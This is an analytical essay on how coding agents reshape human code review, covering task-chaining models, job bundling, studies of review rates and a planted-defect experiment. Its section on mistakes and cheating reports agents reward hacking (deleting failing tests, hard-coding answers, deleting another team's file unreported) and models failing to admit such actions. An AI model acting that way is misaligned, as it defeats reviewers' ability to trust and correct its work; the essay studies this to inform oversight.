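The Microsoft developers spent 4.4 hours a week coding and 2 hours reviewing code, which gives a rough idea of how much time agents could free for review. If agents did all of that coding and developers spent every freed hour on review, review time would rise to 6.4 hours a week, 3.2 times as much as before. Each change would then get 7% more review time if there were three times as many changes, but 20% less if there were four times as many. Agents that also took over debugging would free about another 3.6 hours for review.

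*The Last Human Gate* (2026) notes that when automation removes review work, an organisation may use the freed hours to take on more projects or assign people to something else. Gans mentions an engineer who saves time on documentation and routine debugging and spends it refining a tool they enjoy working on.

At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, review labour and lines of code rose by almost the same percentage in the November figures, so reviewers spent about as much time per line as before. If the focus mechanism has improved review there, it has not done so by giving reviewers more time for each line.

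Firms have the strongest reason to let review improve where one fault can ruin the whole product and is noticed quickly, as in a payment system that charges customers twice. The O-ring model fits such software well, but it fits less well where a fault does slow damage, such as a design that makes every later change harder, because the firm sees the extra features long before it sees the damage. To give reviewers more time for each change, a team may have to limit how many changes its agents submit, leaving some of the capacity it pays for unused.

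## Where the assumption of fixed task boundaries fails

A team short of review time can check less often. For example, a developer can ask an agent for both the design and the code, then review only the code. The original task-based model cannot represent this choice, because it treats design and coding as separate tasks and assigns each to whoever does it more cheaply.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer et al.) models work as a sequence of steps and lets firms choose how many to hand to AI at once. In this model, AI can take over steps that people still do better.

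### One check for several steps

In the model, making the product requires every step in a fixed sequence. (A step here is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a task.) A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it. In the paper's terms, an AI step is augmentation if a person checks the result, and automation if the result goes straight to another AI step. A person has to check the last AI step in any run, so automation in this sense happens only inside a chain, a run of consecutive AI steps with one check at the end.

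These formulas give the average human time that each option takes:

step by hand = t_M

AI step with its own check = t_A / q

chain of n AI steps = t_A(n) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

t_M is the time a person needs to do the step, t_A is the time to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and q is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Dividing by q allows for failed attempts. The model ignores the cost of running the AI.

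In a chain, t_A(n) is the time for the last step alone, so checking each attempt takes the same time whether the chain has two steps or ten. Adding steps only lowers the chance that they all succeed. For example, five steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed 77% of the time.

### Design and code in one request

Suppose the order-cancellation feature has two steps, design and code. A developer can design it in 20 minutes. An AI design takes 18 minutes to check and is right 80% of the time, so getting a correct one takes 22.5 minutes of checking on average, and the developer does the design instead. Writing the code by hand would take two hours. AI code takes 30 minutes to check and is right 90% of the time, so getting correct code takes 33.3 minutes of checking on average, and the agent writes the code. The two steps together take 53.3 minutes of the developer's time.

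If the agent does both the design and the coding, and the developer checks only the code, an attempt succeeds 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). The average time is 30 / 0.72, or 41.7 minutes. The agent therefore does the design, although the developer is better at it, and the developer skips the 18-minute design check.

Inside a chain, it doesn't matter how hard the design is to check. If a proper check took three hours instead of 18 minutes, the chain would still take 41.7 minutes. A quick check at a later step can bring work that takes a long time to check into a chain, even though that work may look safe from automation on its own.

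The chain also lowers the accuracy the AI needs. On its own, an AI design would have to be right more than 90% of the time to beat the developer. In the chain, anything above 62.5% is enough, so an improvement from 62% to 63% moves all the design work from the developer to the AI. Demirer and colleagues find more generally that better AI brings modest gains until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, when the work is suddenly reorganised. A team could therefore lose a human checkpoint after a very small improvement in its agent.

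In the paper's own, more extreme example, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time. Done alone, that step takes 6 units of time by hand and 11.7 with AI. But the step before it is slow for people and reliable for AI, and the step after it is easy for AI. Giving each step to whoever does it better alone takes 35.4 units in total, while having AI do all three in a chain takes 15.6. The paper proves that, however much better a person is at a step, neighbouring steps can exist that make the work take less time overall if AI does that step. The proof compares arrangements of a step and its two neighbours and holds the rest of the workflow fixed.

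### When the check misses faults

The chain in that example succeeds in about a quarter of attempts, so the worker has to recognise roughly three failures for every success. The model assumes the worker catches every failure.

Suppose instead that the developer building the cancellation feature misses 20% of failures. Out of 100 attempts to code the developer's own design, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The developer accepts 2 of the wrong ones, so 2.2% of the 92 accepted changes are wrong. Out of 100 attempts at the chain, 72 are right and 28 are wrong. The developer accepts 5.6 of the wrong ones on average, so 7.2% of the 77.6 accepted changes are wrong.

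| Arrangement | Minutes if checks are perfect | Minutes if checks miss 20% of failures | Wrong work among accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer designs, agent codes | 53.3 | 52.6 | 2.2% |
| Agent does both, developer checks each | 55.8 | 54.0 | 6.8% |
| Agent does both, developer checks only the code | 41.7 | 38.7 | 7.2% |

Most of the increase comes from giving up a human design, which the calculation assumes is always right. Dropping the design check adds only 0.4 percentage points, because the calculation also assumes that a faulty design is as easy to notice in the finished code as in the design itself. That assumption seems optimistic. If the developer accepts half of the attempts with a wrong design, wrong work rises to about 14% of accepted changes.

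A poor check would also look like an improvement to a firm that measured only review time, because a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to another attempt. The time per accepted change falls from 41.7 minutes to 38.7, and to 35.9 if half of the wrong designs get through. In the paper's three-step example, if the check missed 20% of failures, 37% of the accepted results would be wrong.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain might take longer to check, but they say their mechanism still works if the extra time is less than the added step would take on its own. In the cancellation example, the chain is the fastest option only if the developer spends less than 8.4 extra minutes on the design in each final check. A full 18-minute examination would bring the total to 66.7 minutes and make the chain the slowest option in the table. The chain saves time here because the developer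 spends less than half as long checking the design as they would if it were a separate step.

### What one agent request covers

With autocomplete, developers looked at each suggestion before continuing, so chains had one step. Now a single request for the cancellation feature covers design, code and tests, which the original model would place at different points on the line. The developer may not notice that the request left a design decision open.

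If tests are added at the end of the chain, the fastest arrangement in the model can be for the developer to read only the tests, and neither the design nor the code. Suppose an agent writes good tests 95% of the time and a developer can check them in 15 minutes. Because tests are now the last step, the model counts only the time to check them, and the three-step chain takes 21.9 minutes. Checking the code and the tests separately would take 57.5 minutes.

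This result also relies heavily on the assumption that failures at different steps are independent. An agent that has misunderstood the issue will probably build the same mistake into its tests, so the tests won't reveal it. Repeated attempts aren't independent either, since an agent that has misread an issue once may well misread it again.

A team can break the chain by making the agent stop after the design and wait for approval, which adds about 14 minutes per change in the example. The time a stop adds depends on where it comes in the sequence. Another of the paper's examples shows this with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two that AI does fairly well are next to each other, the firm chains them and the work takes 24.2.

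A human step between two agent steps therefore takes time and also prevents the agent steps from forming a chain. Firms gain most by removing approvals from the middle of a process, such as a design review before coding. The pull request review comes later, so firms are more likely to keep it, but the reviewer then has to catch faults that an earlier check would have caught when they were easier to see and fix.

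### Evidence that AI work comes in runs

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model. They took the tasks of 872 US occupations from O*NET and used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to decide which tasks people did with AI, about 13% of the total. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers used another AI model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in order.

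They also used a collection of business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in order. It has no data on AI use, so they matched its 13,482 steps to O*NET tasks with similar wording. Only 15% of the steps matched closely enough, and they counted the rest as done without AI.

The first prediction is that AI tasks come in runs. In the O*NET data, the average run was 1.45 tasks long, longer than in nearly all of 1,000 random rearrangements of the same tasks. An average that low also means that more than half of the runs were a single task. In the business processes, the average run was 1.16 steps, compared with 1.09 by chance. When the O*NET data included only tasks that people do often, runs were longer than expected by chance in eleven of twelve variations, but the difference was clearly beyond chance in only four.

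The second prediction is that a task is more likely to go to AI if the tasks next to it do. In a comparison of similar tasks in different occupations, having an AI task immediately before or after raised the probability by about 11 percentage points, or by 5 to 6 points when the comparison was limited to occupations in the same family. Tasks two places away made little or no difference. The business processes contained too few suitable steps to repeat this test.

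The third prediction is that firms use less AI when the steps suited to it are scattered. An earlier version of the paper found this in the O*NET data, but the October 2026 version finds no clear effect in that data. It does find an effect in the business processes, though the estimated size varies almost sixfold depending on how closely the wording has to match.

Relying on a generated order is a serious weakness. A language model might put similar tasks next to each other because they sound alike, and AI tends to be good or bad at similar tasks, so the sorting itself could have created the runs. To test this, Demirer and colleagues shuffled 345 documented processes and asked GPT-5-mini to put them back in order. It placed 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. It did about as well on records of 215,715 real cases, from traffic fines to hospital care.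 Some of its errors came from misleading labels. In one university's travel records, it put "Request Payment" first, as though an employee were asking for money, but the label referred to the finance system's second-to-last step.

The generated orders contain real information but also a good deal of error. GPT-5-mini's answers to differently worded prompts agreed with each other much more than with the practitioners, so similar results across prompts are only weak evidence that the orders are accurate. Nobody has compared the O*NET orders themselves with how people in those occupations work.

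The data also don't record whether anybody checked the work. The tests count a task as done by AI whether the person collaborated closely with Claude or only gave it an instruction. They support the claim that AI use clusters, but not that checks disappear inside the clusters. A worker who already has Claude open for one task may keep using it for the next and still read every answer. The conversations also predate most of the growth in coding agents, which are much better suited to long chains.

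### Jobs whose contents change

Over a longer period, firms can also change which steps belong to which job. In the chaining model, a job's cost to the firm is the skill it requires multiplied by the time it takes. Adding steps to a job makes it more expensive, because the firm pays for all of the worker's skills all of the time. If the firm splits the job, one worker has to explain the work to the next. A chain requires no skill from workers except the skill to check its last step.

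An earlier version of the paper gives an example with a short step that needs a lot of skill and a long step that needs little. Once AI is good enough, the cheapest arrangement is to have AI do both steps in a chain and hire only the less skilled worker. When the firm makes this change, AI gets both steps right in about 16% of attempts. The model assumes that the worker will reject the other 84%, including attempts that failed at the step the worker lacks the skill to do. This conflicts with Sterz and colleagues' condition for oversight that the overseer knows enough to see a risk.

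*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) is mainly about the boundaries of jobs. In its model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task. If an expert also does simpler tasks, the firm wastes expensive time, but if someone else does them, that person must reconstruct what the expert already knew. Firms set the boundaries between jobs where these two costs balance.

Automation can narrow or widen a job. A machine that takes and returns work in a standard form tends to split the job around it. If running the machine requires knowledge that the worker already has, the job can widen. A coding agent might do both. It takes a written issue and returns a pull request, so one person could write issues and another could review code. But it works much better for someone who knows the business, for example that bank transfers take two days, and this is a reason to give that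 person more of the process, from talking to customers to approving the change.

Gans also finds that AI can rearrange jobs without automating any of their tasks. Suppose an agent only explains unfamiliar code to whoever opens it. Handing over work becomes easier, so a firm can assign design and review to different people. A second person would then check each change, but their understanding of it would come from the agent's explanation.

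Under the model, keeping a set of tasks together in one job can save the most expert job and eliminate a less expert one. A company that requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code, like one Chen and Stratton came across, may keep its senior engineers and stop hiring juniors, who used to write the code.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gans warns that studies of AI and wages can get even the direction of the effect wrong if they assume that jobs keep the same tasks. Gans also notes that a skill that once had no effect on pay may come to dominate it. For developers, that skill could be code review.

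Garicano, Li and Wu similarly argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that employers pay for jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how costly it is to split up the job. Princeton's summary of a talk that discusses their work lists three things that can hold tasks together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can measure only for the job as a whole. All three apply to software. As an example of the third, if a cancellation feature loses the shop money, it may be impossible to tell whether the design, the code or the review was to blame.

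These are theories, and there is little evidence yet on how firms redraw jobs around AI. Autor (2026) says in *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides from March 2026, that "we know almost nothing about this so far".

### Understanding as a by-product of writing

The knowledge that developers gain in one task and use in another is probably the most important of these ties for code review. A developer who writes a feature learns which parts of the system it touches, which approaches don't work and which cases the issue omits. Nobody assigns this learning as a task, and it disappears when an agent writes the feature.

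In *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell argues that employers may combine tasks into jobs because doing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones, and he builds a model around this effect. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who spends half the time coding and half debugging. If AI takes over the coding and the programmer debugs the unfamiliar code half as fast, debugging fills the whole day and AI saves no time.

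The Microsoft developers spent 4.4 hours a week coding and 3.6 hours debugging. If they handed the coding to an agent, they would lose time overall if their debugging speed fell below 45% of its previous level. They probably wouldn't slow down that much, since much of their debugging already involved code that other people had written.

Review differs from debugging because reviewers have always had to understand code written by someone else. But when an agent writes the change, the developer who would have written it, and known it thoroughly, becomes its first reader. Reviewers also stop writing the surrounding code, which is how they used to get to know it.

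The second loss takes time to appear. A reviewer who wrote the shop's payment code last year can still judge an agent's change to it today. After three years of agents' changes, much of that code will be new, and the reviewer will know the new parts only from reading them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 may overstate how sustainable review is, because the reviewers still benefit from having written code themselves. Reading code does teach people something, which is partly why Google valued review, but we don't know whether it teaches enough when nobody on the team writes code.

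This loss concerns knowledge of a particular codebase. Developers would suffer it even if their programming skills stayed intact, so it is a separate problem from the loss of skill that researchers try to measure in experiments with AI assistance.

In the cancellation example, a developer who designed the feature needs 30 minutes to check the code. If a developer who did not design it needs more than 38.4 minutes, the chain no longer saves time, and the developer should keep doing the design work. If reviewers who did not design the feature still spend only 30 minutes, the chain appears to save as much time as before, but they miss more faults because they know less about the design.

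In Trammell's model, workers sensibly keep doing some of the work that machines could do, because it helps them with the rest. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed already do this, but a team may still do too little of it, because the developer spends an afternoon writing the code by hand while much of the benefit goes to whoever reviews or repairs that part of the system next year.

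The model also predicts that automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group gains little, and that automating the rest gains much more. As long as people debug and review, they work more slowly because they are unfamiliar with the agents' code. If agents take over those tasks too, nobody needs to understand the code to keep the work moving, and the firm saves all the time people spent understanding it. The link between writing and reviewing may therefore preserve human review for a while and then give firms a strong reason to abandon it.

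### What the original model can absorb

Much of this fits the original model if we redefine the tasks. We could treat the whole cancellation feature as one task that takes a developer 140 minutes alone (20 for the design and 120 for the code) or 41.7 minutes with an agent. The displacement and productivity effects then work as before.

Demirer and colleagues show another way in which the two approaches are compatible. If every AI step needs its own check, each step goes to a human or AI, whichever costs less, as in the original model. They also show that the combined output of many firms with chains can follow the same kind of formula that Acemoglu and Restrepo use for the whole economy. This result assumes a particular spread of AI quality across firms, so it shows only that the formula is possible.

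The original model is better in one respect, because it includes the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks create work for people. The chaining model holds the set of steps fixed, so it can't be used to predict whether building test environments or directing agents will create such work.

But redefining the tasks works only once we know where their boundaries are. In the example, design moves from the developer to the agent when the share of designs AI gets right rises from 62% to 63%, and this threshold also depends on how long the code takes to check. So we can't predict automation by taking a fixed list of tasks and asking which ones AI can do. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of attempts to measure which jobs AI could affect, suggests adding information about how tasks depend on each other, which researchers could take from job postings and studies of workflows.

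It is harder to keep the original model's single ordering of tasks, in which automation moves steadily towards those where people have the greatest advantage. When tasks form chains, an agent may take over a design step that a person does better, while a person keeps a step that AI does fairly well because that step stands alone between two human steps. So no single ordering determines which tasks are automated, and there is no single frontier between the tasks done by AI and those done by people.

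The dependence of review on writing is even harder to represent, because the model assumes that automating one task doesn't affect how well people do another. We could split review into two tasks, reviewing code in a system that people write and reviewing code in a system that agents write, and make people less productive at the second. But automating the coding would then change which of these tasks exists. The allowance Acemoglu and colleagues make for machine operators doesn't help, because the operators' share of the work may grow as they become less familiar with the code.

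Neither model accounts for wrong work that somebody accepts. Even in the chaining model, which includes checking, work counts as complete once a person approves it. This simplification may be tolerable for studying wages and employment, but the most important number for oversight is the share of faults that reviewers miss, which has to come from studies of people reviewing code.

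## What human reviewers do and catch when agents write the code

The chaining examples assumed that a developer misses either none of an agent's failures or one in five. The true figure depends on how closely people look at agents' changes and what they notice. Researchers can study attention with company records and GitHub data. Detection is harder to study because researchers have to know where the faults are, so the best evidence comes from an experiment with planted faults.

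### Review under a doubled workload

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* is the most detailed study of a single company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software firm set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. The study follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

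The table shows how this changed review, scaled to a company that starts with ten reviewers and 100 pull requests. The later figures are rounded.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved by a person, without a comment | 50 | about 150 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | about 100 |

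The number of pull requests each reviewer handled rose by about 60%. The total number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but about a third of the later ones had no human review.

The median reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done the same amount of detailed review as the number of changes tripled. They approved many of the other changes without comment and left the rest to AI review tools, whose coverage rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests.

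Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and half of the company's changes were approved without comment even before agents wrote much code. The study has some evidence against the possibility that agents' code gave reviewers less to comment on. AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, but the company may have applied the label unevenly. The company was also unusual in allowing unlimited use of AI tools and having a target that gave everybody a reason to get changes merged.

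### Agents' changes on GitHub

Data from public projects cover many more teams but show less about what reviewers were thinking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

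In projects with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing only 30.8% of the human ones, about the same as the 30.1% for agents. But 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human ones. Excluding those instructions and other commands to automated systems, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones.

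Even the remaining comments include remarks like "looks good to me", so not all of them show close reading. Duma and colleagues also counted a silent approval as no review, which understates people's involvement, and did not adjust for the size of the changes.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests to study whether individual reviewers change with experience. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months in 2025. From their earliest reviews to their latest, the share ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

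Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that if reviewers had only learned that agents deserve more trust, approvals would have risen but inspection would have stayed as thorough. However, a reviewer who reads better code just as carefully will also find less to comment on, which weakens the argument. The four agents that the researchers analysed individually all received updates in 2025 that may have improved their code, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether it improved.

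*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a third analysis, points the other way. It found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. Perhaps teams tried merging agents' work without review and then decided against it. Both findings could be right, since a project can have every change reviewed while reviewers read each one less closely.

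The projects closest to AI development show a sharper fall in commenting. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared open-source AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 and in the three quarters up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others.

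Much of that fall may have come from the increase in code. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than in early 2024, or 2.8 times as much. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of the old level. This comparison is rough, but it fits the pattern at the company with the doubling target, where the amount of detailed review stayed the same while everything around it grew.

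Bodkin and colleagues also looked at 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The share of these accounts' changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30% by the end of the study period, or about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. Only 3% to 7% of the changes received any comment on the code. They defined these accounts by volume, so some may run older automation, such as scripts that update version numbers, whose changes need much less review than new features.

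### Why the figures disagree

At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change after the adoption of agents. In the projects Bodkin and colleagues studied, comments per line fell by more than half. Longer changes could explain part of the difference. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request among the company's customers grew from 44 to 72 lines in the year to June 2026. If comments per change rose by 38.6% while changes grew that much, comments per line would fall by 15%.

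But changes at Chen and Stratton's firms don't seem to have grown nearly as much. Lines of code rose only slightly more than pull requests, so the average change became about 6% longer. If those estimates can be combined, comments per line rose by about 30%, so the choice of denominator can't explain why the two studies differ.

The choice of comparison probably matters more. Chen and Stratton's method removes any trend that affected adopters and non-adopters alike. Bodkin and colleagues compared 2026 with 2024. In their data, comments per line fell steeply even for changes with no sign of AI, so comparing those changes with the ones that showed signs of AI would hide most of the decline. Some of the changes with no sign of AI were surely AI-written too, because many developers leave no trace of the tools they use.

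The settings also differ. A firm can pay someone to review every change, while many open-source projects depend on whoever is willing to do it. As Woodruff cautioned, Chen and Stratton's firms are probably better run than most.

At the company with the doubling target, the average number of human comments on a developer's changes rose by about 40% after the target was announced, but the share of changes that received a review with comments fell from 39% to 21%. Either people concentrated their comments on fewer changes, or they made more of them outside formal reviews, where instructions to an agent often appear. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at the company, so a study that counted their comments as human would overstate human review.

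Other differences come from who counts as a reviewer and how researchers weight the data. Agarwal and colleagues found that, for 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. That developer could be counted as an independent reviewer, since the agent wrote the code, or as an author checking their own work. In this data, agents' changes get more independent review than human changes under one definition and less under the other.

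The 8.1-point gap that Bodkin and colleagues found disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from prolific contributors, who have a smaller share of their changes reviewed. For example, if one developer submits 90 changes and people review half of them, while another submits 10 and people review nine, the review rate is 54% across all changes but 70% when averaged over the two developers. The rate across all changes is the better measure of oversight, since a fault does the same damage whoever submitted it.

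Developers report that people review a larger share of AI-generated code than the records suggest. In the November 2026 survey that Kerner reported, by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. CodeRabbit, a review-tool company, sponsored the survey, which is a reason to be wary of its findings about overloaded reviewers but little reason to doubt this one. Respondents may have been thinking of developers who read their own agents' output, or of an official policy. "Manually review" could also mean anything from an hour's study to a glance, and 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown.

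### What people notice

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find faults in an agent's code. They asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks each, using a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's initial code so that it was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a defect that passed the checks in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

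In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose the defect. To find it, a participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got in checking the code.

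| What participants did | Hidden defects |
|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Checked beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it this way | 26 |

They fixed the other two without this kind of targeted checking. Very few participants had relied on the supplied checks alone. The most common failure was running a check that could not have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on the screen but misread it. Participants had checked the code in some way in 65 of 71 cases, so a manager who looked only at whether they had checked would have been satisfied with those 65.

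Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

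Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the contrast is only suggestive.

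The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, as success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The participants were aged 19 to 35, most rated their Python as intermediate, and at least one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. A professional who knows the codebase might do better. But a real pull request is often much longer than one function, and the reviewer doesn't get a complete list of requirements. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite an experiment by Samuel Kaufman and others in which programmers were bad at judging AI-written assertions (statements in code about what must be true) and too sure of their judgements.

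These planted defects broke a stated requirement or made the code fail in an unusual case. Security holes may be harder to find, because a feature can meet every stated requirement and still let an attacker in. We can't tell from the experiment how many security holes people would catch.

If developers in the chaining example missed 61% of failures instead of 20%, wrong work would rise from 2.2% to 6.3% of accepted changes when the developer designs and the agent codes. It would rise from 7.2% to 19% when the agent does both and the developer checks only the code. This is close to a worst case because it treats every failure as one that passes the tests, whereas participants readily noticed the failures that the checks exposed.

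### Mistakes and cheating

An agent that starts the one-hour cancellation period when the payment arrives has misunderstood the issue. But an agent could also understand the issue and be unable to get the tests to pass. It could then delete the failing test, or write code that gives the right answer only for exactly 59 and 61 minutes. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes agents hard-coding solutions to tests and exploiting the tests themselves.

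Reviewers need different methods to catch misunderstandings and cheating. Reading the agent's tests can reveal a misunderstanding, but an agent that cheats can leave tests that look exactly right. To catch cheating, the reviewer also has to read the code or run tests the agent has never seen, so reviewers can't safely save time by reading only the agent's tests.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still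 using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These rates probably don't apply directly to everyday work, since the scenarios presumably all leave room for a shortcut and many everyday tasks don't. If they did, a team that runs 500 agent tasks a month would have about 4 cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and 314 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even so, the choice of model clearly makes a large difference to how much a reviewer can rely on passing tests.

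A low cheating rate doesn't measure honest mistakes. An agent could score 0% on Gray Swan's test and still ignore refunds by mistake. Rare cheating may also be harder to catch. At 0.8%, a reviewer would see an average of 124 honest runs for each dishonest one, and the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment may have relaxed after a single success. The team is still far better off with the more honest agent, even if its reviewers miss every case of cheating.

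An agent's own account of what it did is not reliable. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models whether they had taken any prohibited or suspicious actions, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but called it allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules, so it is not always clear whether a model cheated or made a mistake.

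The agent's reasoning can reveal more than the finished pull request. MIRI cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, but a reviewer who receives only the pull request usually won't see it.

### What flat revert and bug counts can show

So far, the counts don't show more failures after release, though we might expect them if reviewers pay less attention and often miss hidden defects. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and since each developer submitted more pull requests, reports per pull request may have fallen by about a quarter. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly.

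These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If agents' code regularly broke the product within days of release, somebody would have noticed and reverted it. The results also fit research on review from before agents. Few of the comments Bacchelli and Bird classified were about defects, so reviewers could drop many of their comments without letting many more bugs through.

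But the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, so even a slightly smaller share of reverts means many more reverts in total. Customers are affected by the total number of failures, rather than the number per pull request. Developers also have less reason to revert a faulty change if an agent can repair it in ten minutes. The study estimates that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without issue-tracker records, nobody can tell whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

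Revert counts are also too insensitive to show moderate changes in what reviewers catch. Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault that passes the tests, and reviewers catch two in five of these. Then 3% of merged changes are faulty, and the figure would rise to 5% if review stopped. If one in ten of these faults led to a revert within six months, the revert rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. The company study could not reliably have detected a change that small, since its estimate that AI adoption lowered the revert rate by 0.4 points was itself barely distinguishable from zero.

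Faults that take a long time to surface, such as data lost in a migration or an undiscovered security hole, would not appear in these counts. AI's share of pull requests at the company rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so most of the agents' code had been in use for less than six months.

Many firms would not notice a change. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reach production, while 30% said they tracked AI token use. 24% said their organisations tracked no review measures.

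### Whether this review counts as oversight

Reviewers already fall short on the first part of the four-part test of oversight, understanding the change. In the LeadDev survey, 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In answer to another question, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Because confidence was a poor guide in the experiment, these answers may overstate how well reviewers understand the code.

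Reviewers can understand a change without knowing every detail, but they need to know what else it could affect. Only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge this.

The evidence on review time is mixed. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour per pull request rose slightly. At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer handled about 60% more changes, but nobody measured how long they spent on each. AI-labelled changes there took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, but most of that time could be waiting.

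Code review is least effective at finding faults. The experiment was small and artificial, but its participants missed most of the hidden defects despite having advantages that most reviewers lack, including a short piece of code, a written list of requirements and a warning that the checks were incomplete. More time alone would probably not have solved this, because many participants spent their effort on checks that could not have worked.

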